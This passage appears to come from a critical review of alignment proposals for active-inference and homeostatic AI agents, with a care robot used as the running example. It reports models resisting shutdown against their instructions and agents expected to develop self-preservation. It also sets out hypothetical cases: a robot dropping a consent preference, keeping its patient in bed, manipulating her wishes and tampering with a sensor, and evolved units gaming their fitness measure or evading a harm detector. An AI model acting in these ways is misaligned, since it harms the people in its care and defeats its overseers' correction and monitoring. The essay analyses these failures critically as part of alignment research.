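Wen proposes starting the system with "immutable safety constraints" in its prompts, but a model may disobey a prompt even if the prompt never changes. Schlatter and colleagues found that some models resisted shutdown even though the developer's instructions told them to allow it. Wen raises a similar concern about Constitutional AI, a method that trains models on written principles. He warns that these models may learn to give safe-sounding answers that do not match their behaviour. He argues that active inference offers stronger theoretical guarantees, but his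 own agents also express their preferences through a language model.

The preferences can also change without a person rewriting them. If prediction errors stop falling, a higher agent creates new agents with different preferences and starting beliefs. In Wen's harmless example, a system stuck on a puzzle drops the assumption that the number of objects never changes. In a care home, a system might also drop a preference for asking the patient's consent if that preference seemed to be holding it back, unless the designers had made it one of the permanent constraints.

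Wen calls the work conceptual and reports no experiments. He suggests testing the system on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles, and measuring whether the agents accept correction during a task and how far they drift from their original constraints. He also expects self-preservation to emerge and wants researchers to watch what obsolete agents do when they face removal. These tests would be useful, but they could not show how the agents interpret human interests, because solving a visual puzzle doesn't affect anyone's welfare.

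### People as part of the system

Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, propose a network of people and machines in which humans are "integral participants". They say an agent's preferences define what kind of thing it is. If so, an agent that models itself as a companion to people would have to keep up that companionship to maintain itself. Leventov and plex (2022), in *Free Energy Principle*, describe building such ecosystems as both a proposed solution to the problem of aligning AI with human interests and another way of thinking about the problem.

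The agents in the network come to share parts of their generative models, and Friston and colleagues expect shared goals to follow. To illustrate the benefits of sharing, they describe six friends in a dark room who each touch part of an elephant. The friends quickly work out what it is by pooling their reports, but only because they already share the concepts of a trunk, a leg and a tail.

Sharing a model lowers free energy because it makes the participants more predictable to one another. But a robot can make a person more predictable either by learning her habits or by restricting them. If the robot sets when she eats, sleeps and walks, she becomes very easy to predict.

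Friston and colleagues recognise related dangers and want to avoid arrangements that eliminate healthy differences in perspective or resemble those between predators and prey. They also expect that new policies, regulation and ethical norms will probably be necessary, because technology alone can't prevent abuses of power. These conditions are sensible, but they come from the researchers' own values rather than from self-maintenance, since a predator and its prey both maintain themselves. In the paper's roadmap, the theory of shared intelligence is "established", but a proof of principle is still "aspirational".

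Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, define human welfare more exactly. A person's well-being at time $t$ is

$$\text{well-being}(t) = \ln P(d),$$

where $d$ is the data she has at that time and $P$ is her own model of the world. Harm is the negative of this quantity. The robot infers her model from what she does, then acts to keep the harm low.

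Suppose a woman with arthritis has come to expect pain on 90% of days. A painful day then has a surprisal of 0.11 nats and a painless one 2.30, so relief from pain is a harm by this measure. Da Costa and colleagues could reply that a person's model, as they use the term, describes how things should be for her as well as how they usually are. But the robot would then need a way to work out which of her expectations are wishes, and the formula does not provide one.

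They acknowledge other limits. A stone at rest may fit someone's model of the world perfectly without helping them. An agent that understands people well can use that understanding to manipulate them, and even a benevolent one might deceive a person for her own good or override her orders. They therefore suggest that it may be necessary to limit what such agents can do until they understand what benefits people. They leave open how an agent should weigh the welfare of several people, which they call an ethical and societal question.

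In this design, the robot might learn to protect itself because it has to exist in order to help. Survival would then be only a means to helping, which is safer than making survival the goal, but the robot's goals would no longer come from self-maintenance.

### Concern for others in simulated agents

If concern for others grew naturally out of self-maintenance, designers would not need to add it. Experiments with simulated agents suggest that they do.

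Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained agents to keep their own energy near a set point. In the simplest world, only one agent had access to food, and at each step it either ate or passed food to its partner. The episode ended for both if either went ten steps in a row without energy. This shared fate did not lead the first agent to share food, probably because the end of an episode carried no penalty of its own. Letting it observe its partner's energy did not help either. It began to share only when the researchers added the partner's drive to its own:

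$$D = D_{\text{self}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}, \qquad w = 0.5.$$

In a harder version, the agent had to carry food along a row of squares and judge its partner's energy from outward signs. Pairs lasted about 350 steps on average when the agent could observe its partner's need but its own drive did not include that need, and about 2,800 when its drive did. An agent that shared its partner's drive but could not observe the partner's energy fed the partner indiscriminately.

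The agent learned to read the other agent's expressions by studying its own. This worked because the researchers gave both agents the same link between energy and expression. A care robot and its patient don't share such a link, so the way the robot signals a low battery would teach it little about reading the patient's face.

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, found a similar result in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two agents choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each agent scores an action by

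$$G_{\text{social}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,G_{\text{other}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight it gives to the other agent's result. Agents that could predict their partner but had $\lambda = 0$ mostly defected. Cooperation lasted when both agents gave enough weight to each other's results. When one cared much more than the other, the less caring agent exploited it.

A single round shows why. If an agent thinks its partner will cooperate with probability $q$, cooperating has the better score when

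$$\lambda > \frac{1+q}{5}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent cooperates even when it is certain that its partner will defect and leave it with nothing. A dishonest person could easily exploit a robot with this kind of unconditional concern.

In both experiments, the researchers chose how much weight the agent gave to the other agent's welfare. Albarracin and colleagues state that they set this weight, $\lambda$, from outside and that it does not arise from the agent's own needs. Like Yoshida and Man, they also chose what counts as a good result for the other agent, which is easy when welfare is an energy level or a score.

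### A robot that needs its patient to be well

A designer could try to avoid these choices by making the robot's survival depend directly on a person's welfare. Suppose the care robot's charger works only while a monitor shows that the patient is well, meaning that her pulse and temperature are normal and she has not fallen. The robot has a preference of 0.99 for being charged and scores plans by risk alone.

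| Plan | Chance that the charger works | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Help her garden and walk to the shops | 90% | 0.144 |
| Persuade her to stay in bed | 99% | 0 |
| Help her move in with her daughter | 1% | 4.50 |

The robot keeps her in bed, where she is least likely to fall in the short term, and it has a strong reason to stop her moving away. Because it depends on her health, it has a reason to control her as well as care for her, much as a farmer who depends on a healthy herd pays for both a vet and a fence. The robot could also attach the monitor to a healthier person, which is ordinary sensor tampering.

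The designer might add a rule that the charger works only if the patient also says she is content. The robot could meet this condition by gradually convincing her that going out is dangerous and that her daughter is too busy to have her. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that satisfying expressed preferences is too weak a standard, because a system can get people's approval by changing what they want.

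The charger rule also fails the patient when she most needs help. If the battery lasts 12 hours and she has flu for three days, the robot is off for most of her illness. If she is dying, nothing the robot can do will restore its power supply, so the rule gives it no reason to comfort her.

A better design would let the robot charge whenever it needs to and add the patient's needs to its drive, as Yoshida and Man did for their agents. The designer then has to choose the weight $w$ on the patient's needs. Suppose the total drive is the squared battery shortfall plus $w$ times the squared care shortfall, and both shortfalls are 4 units. With $w = 0.5$, one unit of charge reduces the total drive by 7 and one unit of care reduces it by 3.5, so the robot charges first. With $w = 2$, one unit of care reduces it by 14, so the robot cares for the patient first.

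The designer must also choose which of the person's needs to include and a set point for each. If her mobility can never return to its set point, her shortfall stays large and the robot keeps pressing her to exercise, like the agent with the unreachable food target. This version is much better than the charger rule, but its benefits come from a specified measure of her welfare, so it is vulnerable to errors in that measure.

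### An environment where harm does not pay

Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, proposes giving agents no objective and shaping the environment that selects them. He calls this change of approach the OMEGA shift. Small neural networks, which he calls units, live on a grid through which streams of numbers, text, waves and random noise flow. Each unit $i$ has an energy budget $E_i$, and at every step the budget changes by

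$$\Delta E_i = \alpha\,V_i C_i - (\gamma + \beta K_i).$$

Here $V_i$ is the amount of data the unit processes, $K_i$ measures the resources its computation uses, and $\gamma$ is the fixed amount of energy it uses to exist. The researcher sets $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The factor $C_i$ is high when the unit predicts the next data accurately with few active nodes. A unit that runs out of energy disappears, and one with a large surplus can make a randomly altered copy of itself. Units that predict well using few resources survive, although nobody programs them to minimise free energy.

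Zare argues that the usual kind of reward hacking cannot occur here, because it exploits a gap between a measure and what people intended, and the energy equation does not refer to human intentions. But he accepts that the equation is a designed selection criterion. To stop units from exploiting it by passing data straight through, shrinking to a single node or memorising a short pattern, he restricts the constants and makes the data drift over time. He also prevents evolution from changing the threshold at which a node counts as active, because units could otherwise use it to inflate their score. These precautions make sense only if the designer intends the units to compress data properly, so there is still a gap to exploit between the measure and what the designer intended.

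Human welfare does not appear in the equation. Zare hopes to create conditions that make harmful behaviour "energetically unsustainable", but a unit that harms a person loses energy only if the researcher builds in a penalty. Suppose a harmful strategy yields a surplus of 2 energy units per step, and the researcher subtracts 3 whenever a detector registers harm. A unit that is always detected loses 1 per step and soon disappears, but one that is detected half the time gains 0.5 per step on average and can reproduce. Over many generations, selection would favour the units whose harm the detector misses.

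Evolved programs can also sustain themselves in ways that harm other programs. Zare cites Tierra, an early simulation in which self-copying programs competed for processor time and memory, as evidence that evolution works on computers. Parasites evolved in Tierra, and their behaviour harmed their hosts but sustained itself well enough to spread.

Zare acknowledges that the researcher chooses the data, energy requirements, mutation rates and starting population, but doesn't directly control what the units become. He compares this to managing an ecosystem, where one can control the flow of water but not which species will thrive. He thinks giving up this control is worthwhile if the researcher designs the environment carefully enough. However, he doesn't guarantee that the emergent behaviour will be safe, and he leaves open whether complex units could develop internal goals that conflict with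 the conditions that selected them.

He also predicts that separate runs will produce very different populations. If so, one population passing a safety test would be weak evidence that the next would be safe, even with the same settings. Correcting a harmful population would also be difficult, because after changing the conditions, the researcher would have to wait to see what evolved.

The proposal is still theoretical. Zare plans a first experiment to test six predictions: that units will specialise, avoid random noise, form food chains, develop differently in separate runs, grow more complex and use energy more efficiently. None of them is about whether the units help or harm people.
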